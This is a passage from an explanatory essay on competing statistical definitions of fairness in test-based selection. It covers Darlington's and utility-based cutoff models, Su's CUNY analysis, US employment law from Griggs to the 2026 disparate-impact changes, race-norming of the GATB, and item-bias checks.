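A small change to the coin example shows why no list of statistical conditions can be the whole definition of fairness. Suppose each coin in room B has either two heads or two tails, and anyone could find out which by turning it over. Six of the ten coins labeled 0.6 have two heads, as do four of the ten labeled 0.4. The predictor examines room A's coins thoroughly but doesn't bother to turn over any in room B and relies on their labels instead.

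The scores and outcomes are the same as before, so the table is unchanged and calibration still holds. But now the people in room B have a legitimate complaint. Four of them had two-headed coins and received a prediction of tails only because the predictor was careless about their room. Nobody could discover this from the scores, outcomes and room assignments.

Hedden notes that computer scientists call such conditions "oblivious" because they ignore how a score came about. The example supports Hunter and Schmidt's conclusion that one needs to know more than the statistics. It also shows why Hedden says that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. A college with detailed records on one group and crude ones on another can produce perfectly calibrated scores for both.

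Here, comparing errors is more useful than checking calibration. The error rate of 40% in room B, against 20% in room A, would give someone a reason to ask whether the predictor could do better. The inquiry would end if they found ordinary biased coins, but if the coins were two-headed, they would have found the unfairness. A college could likewise use Cole's condition as a reason to investigate the test without using it to set cutoffs.

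### Claims on the same place

Even a perfectly fair prediction doesn't settle whom a college should admit. Hedden separates whether a prediction is fair from how to act on it, and allows that acting on a fair prediction may lead to bad or unjust results. He compares this to a charge for driving into a crowded city, which reduces traffic but takes a larger share of poor drivers' income. The city could keep the charge and cut taxes on low earners to offset it. Similarly, a society could keep a fair algorithm unchanged and address injustice through reparations, taxes or different cutoffs for different groups.

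That last option matters for the older dispute because Thorndike's and Cole's rules both lead to different cutoffs for different groups. The coin argument refutes the claim that a test must be unfair whenever it violates their conditions, but it doesn't rule out using their rules as policies for dividing places. Hedden acknowledges that remedies outside the algorithm are sometimes unavailable, because the people who design a score often have no power over taxes or admissions policy. In some cases that may be a good reason to modify or abandon the score, even if it is fair.

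A college that controls its cutoffs faces claims that no single rule can satisfy. In Case B, the single cutoff admits about 36% of the majority applicants who would succeed but only about 10% of the minority applicants who would succeed, which gives able minority applicants a reason to object. Under Cole's rule both figures become 32%, but a majority applicant with a 68% chance of success loses a place to a minority applicant with a 50% chance, and so also has a reason to object. Neither objection depends on a factual mistake, and the college can't give the same place to both applicants.

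Moral argument can still help decide which complaint should count for more. The minority applicant's case is stronger if the college knows the test misses ability in that group and has done little about it. The majority applicant's is stronger if the college has looked hard for better information, or if students who fail leave with large debts. These circumstances vary, so they can support Cole's rule at one college and equal risk at another.

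Whether places are limited also matters. A state that licenses drivers can pass everyone who meets its standard, so it can require the same chance of safe driving from everyone without taking a license from one person to give it to another. An able driver who fails because the test is imperfect can take it again. A college with 100 places could also let people apply again, but it would still have only 100 places.

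## Can stated values settle the choice by calculation?

By the mid-1970s several participants in the dispute had stopped looking for the right definition of fairness. They proposed that a college state how much it values each possible result of a selection decision, then calculate which cutoffs give the greatest expected value. Colleges with different values would use different cutoffs, and their critics could argue about the values directly.

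### Darlington's k

Darlington made the first proposal of this kind in 1971. He wanted to replace the term "cultural fairness" with "cultural optimality" because, as Su explains, this separates a policy question from a factual one. The policy question is how much later performance a college is willing to give up to select a member of a particular group. The factual question is how well the test predicts performance once the college has made that allowance.

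The allowance is the number k. With C equal to 1 for majority applicants and 0 for minority applicants, the college ranks everyone by their predicted value of

Y − k × C

A committee could find its k by comparing pairs of applicants. Suppose it has no preference between a minority applicant with a predicted grade of 2.50 and a majority applicant with a predicted grade of 2.75. Its k is then 0.25 grade points, the value Cole used in her cases.

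Because k is measured in grades, its effect on the cutoffs depends on the test. If one regression line fits both groups, then

gap between cutoffs, in SDs of the test = (k, in SDs of the outcome) ÷ r

This gives the ten-point gap in Case B, where k is half an SD and r is 0.5. If r were 0.25, the gap would be 20 points, even if the committee were no more generous. Each test point would predict a smaller difference in grades, so it would take more points to make up the same quarter of a grade.

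Cole objected that Darlington's rule favors one group from the start and that a college using it may overlook the importance of the outcome. The warning is fair when k is large. If k were two full grade points, predicted grades would hardly affect which group the admitted applicants came from. But a small k leaves predicted grades with most of the influence, and anyone can see how large k is.

### From values to a threshold

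Darlington's bonus goes to every minority applicant selected, including those who will fail. Alan Gross and Su published a more flexible model in 1975, and Nancy Petersen had introduced the same idea in 1974. In their model, the college assigns a value to each of the four cells, and these values can differ by group. Petersen and Novick recommended this approach in 1976 after rejecting the group definitions. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that Petersen and Novick saw "high social utility in equalizing opportunity and reducing disadvantage", and a college could include that utility in its values.

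Richard Sawyer, Nancy Cole and James Cole also analyzed selection in terms of utilities that year. They described the underlying conflict as "equal treatment for equal prediction" versus "equal selection for equal success".

Suppose a college chooses these values:

| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 1 | −1 |
| Rejected | 0 | 0 |

If an applicant's chance of success is p, selecting that person has an expected value of p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1), or 2p − 1. Rejecting the person has a value of 0. The college should therefore select anyone whose chance of success is above .5.

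For other values, let the *gain* be the difference between selecting and rejecting someone who would succeed, and the *loss* the difference between rejecting and selecting someone who would fail. Selecting an applicant is better when p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × loss, which means that p must be above

threshold = loss ÷ (gain + loss)

If the college raises the value of one group's successes to 1.5, that group's threshold becomes 1 ÷ 2.5, or .4. Of five applicants with a .4 chance, two would succeed and three would fail, for a total value of 2 × 1.5 − 3 = 0. On the test used for groups A and B, a chance of .5 corresponds to a score of 50 and a chance of .4 to a score of about 45.6.

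The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so the committee can state how many failures it would accept for one more success instead of setting all four values separately.

The method also avoids the problem of converses that troubled Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's rules, because it counts selections and rejections together.

### When places are limited

Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection*, solved the problem for both "quota-free" and "restricted" selection. A quota here is a limit on the total number of people selected, not a share reserved for a group. A licensing board without such a limit can apply each group's threshold directly. But the college in Case B has only 100 places, and half of the 400 majority applicants have a chance of success above .5.

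The college then fills its places with the applicants who have the highest expected value. At the best pair of cutoffs, the last applicant admitted from each group has the same expected value:

p₁ × gain₁ − (1 − p₁) × loss₁ = p₂ × gain₂ − (1 − p₂) × loss₂

If the gain and loss are the same for both groups, p₁ must equal p₂, whatever their size. This is the equal risk rule. A college with a fixed number of places and no preference between the groups therefore doesn't need to put numbers on its values.

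If the college values a minority success at 1.5 and leaves the other values unchanged, the equation becomes 2.5 × p₁ − 1 = 2 × p₂ − 1, so p₁ is 0.8 times p₂. In Case B this gives cutoffs of 51.7 for the minority and 57.7 for the majority, where the chances of success are .54 and .67. The college admits about 12 minority applicants, compared with four under the equal risk rule.

A college could place more value on minority applicants' successes, or it could count their failures as a smaller loss. Su compared these options in 81 hypothetical situations. When there were places for a fifth of all applicants, raising the gain from minority successes by half led to the selection of 37% of minority applicants on average, and halving the loss from minority failures led to the selection of 34%. When there were places for three fifths, raising the gain led to the selection of 68% and halving the loss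 to 74%. The value of a success matters more when places are few, because most applicants near the cutoffs would succeed. With more places, the college reaches applicants who are more likely to fail, so the loss from a failure matters more.

These models treat all successes as equally valuable, however good the grades. *The linear utility model for optimal selection* (Mellenbergh and van der Linden, 1981) instead lets value rise steadily with the outcome, as Darlington had. These different assumptions help explain why two of the older rules differ. Suppose a college has limited places and values everyone's results by the same standard. If it cares only whether students pass, it should use the equal risk rule. If it values every extra grade point equally, it should use the regression rule, which admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades. Adding a fixed bonus for one group's members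 gives Darlington's rule.

Petersen also gave a Bayesian version, which allows for uncertainty about the regression line itself. A college that has taught few minority students is less certain of their line, which generally moves their estimated chances of success toward one half. When places are scarce, that hurts applicants predicted to pass comfortably. Cole's complaint that applicants suffer for an institution's ignorance therefore applies to this method too.

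### What values do the older rules imply?

Anyone can also run the calculation backwards, starting from a pair of cutoffs and looking for values that would justify them. Take Cole's cutoffs in Case B, 49.8 for the minority and 58.1 for the majority. The common regression line gives predicted grades of

- Minority: 2.5 + 0.025 × (49.8 − 50) = 2.495
- Majority: 2.5 + 0.025 × (58.1 − 50) = 2.70

The pass mark is 2.5 and the standard error is 0.43. The minority applicant is predicted to finish almost exactly at the pass mark, so the chance of success is about .50. The majority applicant is predicted to finish 0.47 standard errors above it, so the chance is about .68.

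Now suppose that a majority success is worth 1, any failure −1 and any rejection 0. The majority applicant at the cutoff has an expected value of .68 − .32, or .36. If v is the value of a minority success, the minority applicant at the cutoff has an expected value of .50 × v − .50. Setting this equal to .36 gives a v of about 1.7. Here are the results for all the rules:

| Rule | Chance at minority cutoff | Chance at majority cutoff | Implied value of a minority success |
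|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability | .69 | .66 | 0.9 |
| Regression and equal risk | .66 | .66 | 1.0 |
| Thorndike | .53 | .67 | 1.6 |
| Cole | .50 | .68 | 1.7 |
| Darlington, k = 0.5 | .46 | .69 | 2.0 |

But other values would justify the same cutoffs. A college would also arrive at Cole's cutoffs if it valued successes equally and considered a minority failure only a little over a quarter as bad as a majority failure. So would a college that added a bonus worth just over a third of a success for every minority applicant it admitted, whether or not the applicant succeeded. People could disagree strongly about these three policies, but nobody could tell which one a college was using by looking at its admissions decisions.

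The implied values also change with the applicants. If failures count equally, a minority success under Cole's rule is implicitly worth the same as a majority success in Case A and nearly five times as much in Case D. In Case B, where the groups trade places, it is worth 0.4 times as much. Su considered this a basic fault in any rule that leaves its values unstated, because a college could end up acting on values it would reject.

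Cole could answer that she never proposed to maximize a total. In her view, applicants who would succeed have a claim to equal chances, and how much meeting that claim lowers the total varies from one set of applicants to another. The four-cell model can't express such a claim directly, because it values each applicant's result separately and then adds the values, while equality of chances depends on how the results are distributed between groups.

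### The hidden values of a real university

Su applied the backward calculation to four colleges of the City University of New York, comparing applicants from mostly nonwhite high schools with applicants from mostly white ones. At the college with 134 applicants discussed earlier, Su's figures imply that an applicant at the cutoff had a 50% chance of success if from a mostly nonwhite school and a 98% chance if from a mostly white one. If failures count equally, the college acted as if a success in the first group was worth nearly three times as much as one in the second. At the other three colleges, the ratios were about 1.6, 2.7 and 3.1.

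Su also compared women and men from 12 high schools. For ten of the schools, women at the cutoff had a better chance of success than men did, as if the university valued women's successes less. For the other two, the reverse was true. One central office handled admissions, and Su thought it unlikely that the office would value men's and women's results differently from one high school to another. Su therefore attributed the inconsistency to selecting people without stating any values.

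That may be right, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Su acknowledged that the procedures studied might be hypothetical. If the office used something missing from Su's data, the applicants at its real cutoff were different people with different chances. Some comparisons were also small, with only 22 or 23 men from two of the schools.

### Who chooses the numbers?

Su suggested that a committee of faculty and students should set the values at a college, and that personnel staff and management should set them at a firm. They would consider the cost of the program, the benefit to the institution, and what a successful person might contribute to the institution and to their own group.

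The members of such a committee may want very different thresholds. Su noted that an institution may think it worse to admit someone who fails than to reject someone who would succeed, while applicants may think the opposite. If the institution considers the first mistake twice as bad as the second, its threshold is two thirds, whereas applicants who consider the second twice as bad have a threshold of one third. These thresholds express in numbers the disagreement Cole described between the institution's interests and the applicant's. The calculation doesn't determine which threshold the committee should use or how much weight each side should have.

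Su conceded that these values are difficult to judge and that even one person, asked repeatedly, tends to give inconsistent ones. Psychologists' scaling methods produce more reliable numbers, but often by treating some of the inconsistencies as error. The psychologist Amos Tversky found that people whose choices violated utility theory were not inclined to change them even after being told about the violation.

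The uncertainty matters because small changes in the values can change who gets many of the places. In Case B, with all the other values unchanged, a college that values a minority success at 1.25 admits about 8 minority applicants. At 1.5 it admits 12, and at 2 it admits 21. A committee member who can't decide between 1.5 and 2 is undecided about nine of the 100 places.

One of Su's examples shows why a committee should look at the results before it accepts its own numbers. A training program has 1,000 places and 2,500 applicants, 30% of them from a minority. About 31% of the minority and 69% of the majority would succeed, and the test's correlation with success is 0.2 for the minority and 0.4 for the majority. Su put the loss from a minority failure at $5,000 and the loss from every other mistake at $10,000, reasoning that an institution trying to recruit minority members would mind their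 failures less. Su calculated that using the cutoffs that maximize expected value instead of Cole's could save $1,045,000.

Under those cutoffs, however, the program admits essentially none of its 750 minority applicants, although about 230 of them would succeed. A minority applicant needs a 57% chance of success to be admitted, and the test predicts so poorly for the group that almost nobody's score is high enough. An institution that had chosen these values in order to recruit minority members would surely want to change them. (Much of the million dollars isn't money in the bank either, since the total includes a $10,000 charge for each able applicant rejected.)

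Revising the values after seeing the results is reasonable, and people often discover what they care about this way. But if a committee keeps adjusting the values until it likes the list of people admitted, it is deciding by its judgment of the list rather than by calculation.

### Is it fair to value the same success differently?

In the example where a minority success counts for 1.5, the college rejects a majority applicant with a 65% chance of success and admits a minority applicant with a 55% chance. The college can explain exactly why, which it could not do under Thorndike's rule. The rejected applicant may still object that a degree would be worth just as much to them as to the admitted applicant.

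The college's best answer is that its values include benefits to other people. A medical school, for example, might put more value on graduates who are likely to work in towns with few doctors. But this is a reason to favor applicants who are likely to work in those towns, whatever their group. If the school uses race as a substitute for that likelihood, it will favor some applicants who would never go and pass over others who would.

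Both kinds of individualist that Hunter and Schmidt describe would reject any bonus for belonging to a group. A supporter of quotas would accept one only if it produced the required share of places. Since 1991, federal law has also barred American employers from adjusting test scores or cutoffs by race or sex, so they can calculate what a group-specific value would imply but can't apply it through the test.

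### Stated values or hidden ones

Defenders of the method can accept most of these criticisms and answer that the alternative is worse. A college that adopts one of the older rules still trades some people's successes for others', at a rate that nobody chose and few people know. Thorndike himself wrote in 1974 that "one's value system is deeply involved" in judging fair use (quoted in Hutchinson and Mitchell). Su argued that stating the values lets everyone affected see and dispute them, but accepted that no procedure would seem fair to everyone, because people who disagree with the values will consider the result unfair.

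This is a good argument for calculating what a rule implies before adopting it. In Case D, Cole's rule gives its last minority place to someone with a 25% chance of success while turning away majority applicants with a 70% chance. The equal risk rule admits nobody from the minority. Supporters of each rule should know these results, and they can learn from them without accepting that fairness means maximizing a total.

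The argument is less persuasive as a claim that calculation can settle the dispute. Once a committee has agreed on its values, it can use the method to find the best cutoffs and apply the same standard to next year's applicants. But most of the original disagreement was about those values and about whether equal chances matter apart from the total, and the committee still has to decide both.

More recent research on algorithms often uses the same reasoning. "Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" (2017) weighs the drawbacks of detaining a defendant against the crime that detention may prevent. If these drawbacks and benefits are the same for everyone, the best policy is to detain people above a single level of risk, which is the equal risk rule again. Requiring equal rates across groups generally leads to different thresholds for different groups, and researchers can then measure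 how much the requirement reduces public safety. That reduction doesn't show that the requirement is wrong, because the calculation gives no value to equality itself.

Other researchers use social welfare functions, a tool from economics that can account for both the total benefits and how they are distributed. Suppose a job raises one applicant's income from $20,000 to $40,000 and another's from $60,000 to $80,000. If welfare increases with the logarithm of income, a common assumption, the first applicant's gain counts about 2.4 times as much. The extra weight comes from income, so the college or employer doesn't have to assign a value to anyone's race. But a different curve relating welfare to income would give a different weight, so someone still has to defend the choice of curve.

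## What did employers, regulators and testing bodies do without an agreed definition?

Employers and regulators had to act before psychologists agreed on a definition. In 1971, the year Thorndike and Darlington proposed theirs, the Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that an employer can violate Title VII without intending to discriminate. Duke Power had required a high school diploma and a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lawyers call this kind of violation *disparate impact*. An employer could defend a test by showing it was related to job performance, but the Court did not choose among the definitions of fairness.

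### The Uniform Guidelines

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice replaced two differing sets of federal guidelines with one, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the best-known provision, the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

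The four-fifths rule compares only selection rates, so it is closest to independence. In Case B, the minority's selection rate is 0.19 times the majority's under the regression rule, 0.62 times under Thorndike's and 0.78 times under Cole's. An employer could follow any of these three rules and still show adverse impact. When average scores are one SD apart, as in groups A and B, a single cutoff satisfies the four-fifths rule only if the employer hires at least about 96% of the higher-scoring group.

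Like Thorndike's ratio, the four-fifths rule can give a very different result if we compare rejection rates instead of hiring rates. An employer that hires 90% of one group and 75% of another passes, even though it rejects the second group two and a half times as often. An employer that hires 10% and 7% fails, even though it rejects the groups at similar rates, 90% and 93%. The agencies allowed for exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still count against an employer if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small or special recruiting has made a group's applicants unusual.

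An employer can lawfully keep using a test that has adverse impact if it validates the test, for instance by showing that scores predict job performance. Under the technical standards in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), a statistically significant correlation is generally enough to show a relationship. That requires a correlation of about 0.2 with 100 workers, but only about 0.06 with 1,000. The agencies set no minimum correlation, but warned that they would look closely at a low one from a large study if the adverse impact was also large. They also expected employers to look for alternatives, and to prefer the procedure with less adverse impact when two were about equally valid.

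### A "developing concept"

A test that predicts job performance can predict it differently for different groups. The agencies therefore added a section on fairness, in which they admitted that fairness was "a developing concept" and described unfairness in two ways.

Under the first description, a test may be unfair if one group scores lower than another and the difference is not reflected in job performance. That covers Case A, where the groups perform equally well. It is less clear whether it covers Case B, where a one-SD gap in scores goes with a half-SD gap in performance. Cleary would accept the test in Case B as fair, and Thorndike would not.

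The second description is closer to Cleary's definition. Under it, a test is unfair if members of a group do better or worse on the job than their scores indicate, compared with members of other groups. But the remedy is ambiguous. The employer may replace the test, or keep it and change its use so that the probability of success on the job is compatible with "the probability of being selected". This second option resembles Guion's principle if it applies to individuals, and Thorndike's ratio if it applies to whole groups.

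Few employers had to resolve the ambiguity. The agencies expected fairness studies mainly from test developers and from employers with many people in the same job. Other employers could generally keep using a validated test. Limiting the expectation this way was realistic, since even very large studies can miss a difference in how well a test predicts for two groups, as Aguinis and colleagues later showed.

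### The FAA's dilemma

The FAA had enough people that it needed to consider fairness studies. Its air traffic controllers had to pass a training program to keep their jobs, so the Guidelines applied to training as well as hiring. Mary Lewis, a researcher at the agency, compared Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's definitions in a 1979 simulation study, *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*.

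Lewis examined 100 samples under 18 conditions. These combined selection rates and success rates of 60%, 70% and 80% with the two correlations, all based on the FAA's recent experience. Since the statistics gave no reason to prefer any of the three definitions, Lewis concluded that the choice would depend on the agency's own fairness goals and on further definition by federal law.

But both groups came from one population, so the study couldn't show the definitions conflicting. Lewis acknowledged that real groups often differ, and warned that an employer who satisfied one definition at hiring could have problems later.

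Suppose groups A and B from the earlier example apply to be controllers, and success means passing the training. The table gives group B's rate divided by group A's at each stage, so a figure below 0.80 violates the four-fifths rule.

| Cutoffs for A and B | Hiring | Passing the training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 (regression) | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 50 and 45 (Thorndike) | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 50 and 40 (equal selection rates) | 1.00 | 0.68 |

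With a single cutoff, the agency has adverse impact in hiring but not in training. With equal selection rates, the adverse impact occurs in training instead, where 45% of group B's recruits pass, compared with 67% of group A's. Thorndike's cutoffs produce adverse impact at both stages.

Lewis suggested that an employer in this position might change its recruiting to seek minority applicants who were more like the majority in the characteristics that predict success. If that worked, the base rates would move closer together and the definitions would disagree less, though the change would do little for people who were already applying.

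### Within-group scoring

The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, tried a more direct solution. It supplied the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) to state employment offices, which used it to decide whom to refer to employers. By 1980 the Service had concluded from its research that the battery could predict performance in nearly every job. But Black test takers scored on average about one standard deviation below white test takers, and Hispanic test takers about half a standard deviation below.

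From 1981, the agency experimented with scoring applicants separately within three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993). *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), a critical account by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, reports that for many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became a percentile score of 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. Offices then referred the people with the highest percentiles, which produced equal referral rates. Applicants never learned about the adjustment.

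The Justice Department threatened to sue for reverse discrimination. In 1986 the two sides agreed that the Employment Service would stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences' National Research Council had reviewed it. The committee reported in 1989 that the GATB was not biased against Black or Hispanic workers by the regression definition, and that it slightly overpredicted Black workers' performance. The committee still recommended adjusting the scores. Its reason, which is also Cole's argument, was that able minority workers had a smaller chance of referral than equally able majority workers.

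One of the committee's examples used data on 91 white and 45 Black carpenters. Gottfredson prints the counts, so we can compare them by each definition, treating a passing score as selection:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share who passed the test | 76% | 29% |
| Share who were good workers | 78% | 36% |
| First row ÷ second row (Thorndike) | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Good workers who passed (Cole) | 85% | 50% |
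| Poor workers who failed (converse of Cole) | 55% | 83% |
| Workers who passed and were good, as a share of those who passed (Linn) | 87% | 62% |
| Workers who failed and were poor, as a share of those who failed (converse of Linn) | 50% | 75% |

The committee stressed that 85% of good white carpenters passed but only 50% of good Black carpenters did. An employer might care more that 87% of the white carpenters who passed were good workers, compared with 62% of the Black carpenters who passed. Neither comparison is precise. There were only 16 good Black carpenters, so their true pass rate could easily be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

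The committee gave a moral reason for its choice, which was that the shortcomings of tests should not fall more heavily on groups already burdened by discrimination. Gottfredson objected that this was a political judgment presented as science, since the committee had called the adjustment "scientifically justified". The objection is fair, because the data show who bears each kind of error but not which kind matters more. Gottfredson's preference for accurate prediction also rests on a judgment that the data cannot settle.

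The committee also calculated how large an adjustment its argument required. If one regression line fits both groups, the gap in outcomes is r times the gap in scores. Darlington's version of Cole's condition allows a gap in scores of only r times the gap in outcomes. The gap that remains after adjustment is therefore

r × r × original gap in scores

With a correlation of 0.3, the adjustment leaves 9% of the original gap. The committee put most of the GATB's correlations between 0.2 and 0.4, so the adjustment would remove 84% to 96% of the gap. Within-group scoring removes all of it, and the committee slightly preferred that method because it was simpler and gave nearly the same results. Critics replied that the committee had underestimated the correlations and so overstated the adjustment needed.

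Gottfredson estimated that with the adjustment, six more good Black carpenters would pass, but so would 12 more poor ones, and only 45% of the Black carpenters who passed would then be good. The estimate assumes a correlation of 0.4 and an employer who hires everyone who passes. An employer who took only the highest scorers would get better results.

Gottfredson also objects, less convincingly, that the adjustment mostly helps higher-scoring minority applicants, not the able ones whom the test wrongly rejects. But the applicants who gain a place are those who score between the old cutoff and the new one. The old cutoff excluded all of them, including those who could do the job.

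### What did the 1991 ban rule out?

The committee's definition entered the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill, which President George H. W. Bush vetoed. When supporters tried again the next year, opponents called the legislation a quota bill, and the sponsors accepted a ban on score adjustment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

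This prevents employers from using Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's rules when those rules call for separate cutoffs, which they generally do if groups differ. It also rules out Darlington's bonus and any quota that an employer would fill by lowering one group's cutoff.

The ban also affects the regression and equal risk rules, because they require separate cutoffs when the groups have different prediction lines. In Case A, for example, an employer may replace the test but can't correct the scores or lower the minority's cutoff. The law comes closest, of Hunter and Schmidt's three ethical positions, to qualified individualism, which forbids using group membership even to improve a prediction.

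The 1991 Act covers employment, not college admission. But in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so a college would also find separate cutoffs by race very hard to defend in court.

Employers can still change the test, weight its parts differently or move the cutoff, as long as they do so for everyone. In the early 1990s some psychologists also proposed *banding*, in which an employer treats scores as equal if the difference between them could easily be due to chance. For a common 95% standard, the width of a band is

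1.96 × √2 × √(1 − reliability), in SDs of the test

In Gottfredson's example, the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which has a reliability of 0.88, the band is 0.96 standard deviations wide, about the same as the average difference between Black and white test takers. The only version of banding that largely removed adverse impact had employers choose minority applicants first within each band. Choosing at random within a band treats everyone in it alike but reduces adverse impact much less. Banding is also an odd way for an employer to choose, since one applicant can be likelier to do the job well even when the score difference is too small to be statistically reliable.

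### Checking the questions

Test publishers had a less controversial option, which was to look for unfair questions. Cleary had started there in the 1960s before turning to whole tests. By the late 1980s publishers were routinely checking for *differential item functioning* (DIF), which occurs when people in different groups who have about the same ability do substantially differently on a question. Ability usually means the total test score, so a question has no DIF if, for every total score t,

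P(correct | total score t, group A) = P(correct | total score t, group B)

Matching on total score matters because two groups can differ in what they know. Suppose that in both groups, 40% of people with a total score of 20 answer a question correctly, as do 80% of those with a score of 40. If three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B score 40, and the rest score 20, then 70% of group A and 50% of group B answer correctly. The raw gap is 20 percentage points, but the question has no DIF.

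The best-known attempt to do without matching came from a lawsuit. In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company sued over the Illinois licensing exam for insurance agents, which ETS had developed. In a 1984 settlement, ETS agreed to give preference to questions that at least 40% of both Black and white test takers answered correctly, and on which the two groups' correct-answer rates differed by no more than 15 percentage points. The question above would not get this preference. In 1987 the president of ETS, Gregory Anrig, said publicly that the settlement had been a mistake.

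The settlement's rule can also miss questions that do have DIF. Suppose that among people who scored 20, 50% of group B and 30% of group A answer a question correctly, and that among those who scored 40, 90% of group B and 70% of group A do. With the same mix of scores as before, 60% of each group answers correctly overall, so the raw gap is zero even though the question favors group B at both scores.

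Matching test takers by total score cannot reveal unfairness when every question is equally unfair to a group, because the group's total scores are then too low as well. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights therefore reported that item checks are acceptable only if the test has already passed a check of its predictions, as in Cleary's definition.

Neither method determines where an employer should put the cutoff. A test with no DIF in any question could still produce the scores in Case B, where the rules select very different numbers of minority applicants. Item checks can improve a test, but the definitions of the 1970s conflict mostly over how to use its scores.

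### The professional Standards

Three American associations, representing psychologists, education researchers and measurement specialists, jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. According to Gottfredson, the 1985 edition endorsed the regression definition as a check for bias, but did not endorse Cole's definition or any other rule of fair selection, because it treated bias as a technical matter and fairness as a social and political one.

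The 1999 edition gave fairness its own chapter, which set out several meanings of the word. It rejected the view that fairness requires equal pass rates, but said that large differences should prompt a closer look at the test. For selection, it again described equal regression lines as the widely accepted condition for lack of bias.

In 2014 the writers moved fairness to the opening part of the book, next to validity and reliability. They treated it mainly as a question of whether scores mean the same thing for everyone who takes the test, including people with disabilities and people who are still learning English. Different prediction lines remained a sign of bias. None of the three editions tells an employer to equalize the chances of those who would succeed, or to choose any other way of dividing places between groups. (The Guidelines in the 2024 federal code still refer employers to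 the edition of 1974.)

Cole had reached a similar position in a paper for the Commission, written when she was executive vice president of ETS. She advised against expecting "one single number" to settle whether a test is fair. In her example, women earned higher college grades than their SAT scores predicted. That looks like bias under Cleary's definition, but women also took fewer courses in subjects such as physics and calculus, where high grades were rarer.

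In *The New Faces of Fairness* (2001), Cole and her ETS colleague Michael Zieky called the results of research on test fairness disappointing. Researchers had not produced a generally agreed method for deciding whether a test is fair, or a statistic that could settle whether a single question is fair.

### The law in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations.

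The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, then advised the EEOC that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers who fear liability will make decisions based on race to avoid it. The opinion cites New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed the others. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that the city had violated Title VII by doing so.

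In the Office's view, unequal results matter only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. The Office would presume that aptitude tests are related to the job, so an employer would not need a validation study. Someone who challenged a test would have to prove that it caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less of one.

If employers stop doing validation studies, there will be less evidence about fairness by almost any definition. Calculating selection rates requires only hiring records, but Cleary's, Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's definitions all require data on outcomes for each group.

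Former leaders of federal civil rights agencies disputed the opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argued that the Supreme Court has long treated the two parts of Title VII as compatible, and that the Office relied heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

On 31 July 2026 OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that employment practices be related to the job. The EEOC planned to rescind its version too. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, which would take effect in January 2027 and would not bind the other agencies that use the Guidelines. In October the proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC does not appear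 to have issued the final rule by early December.

The Justice Department can't repeal a statute or overrule *Griggs*. The 1991 Act still allows disparate impact suits and bans score adjustment. Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that rejected applicants can bring cases themselves. Experts interviewed for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) therefore advised employers to keep checking for adverse impact and validating their tests.
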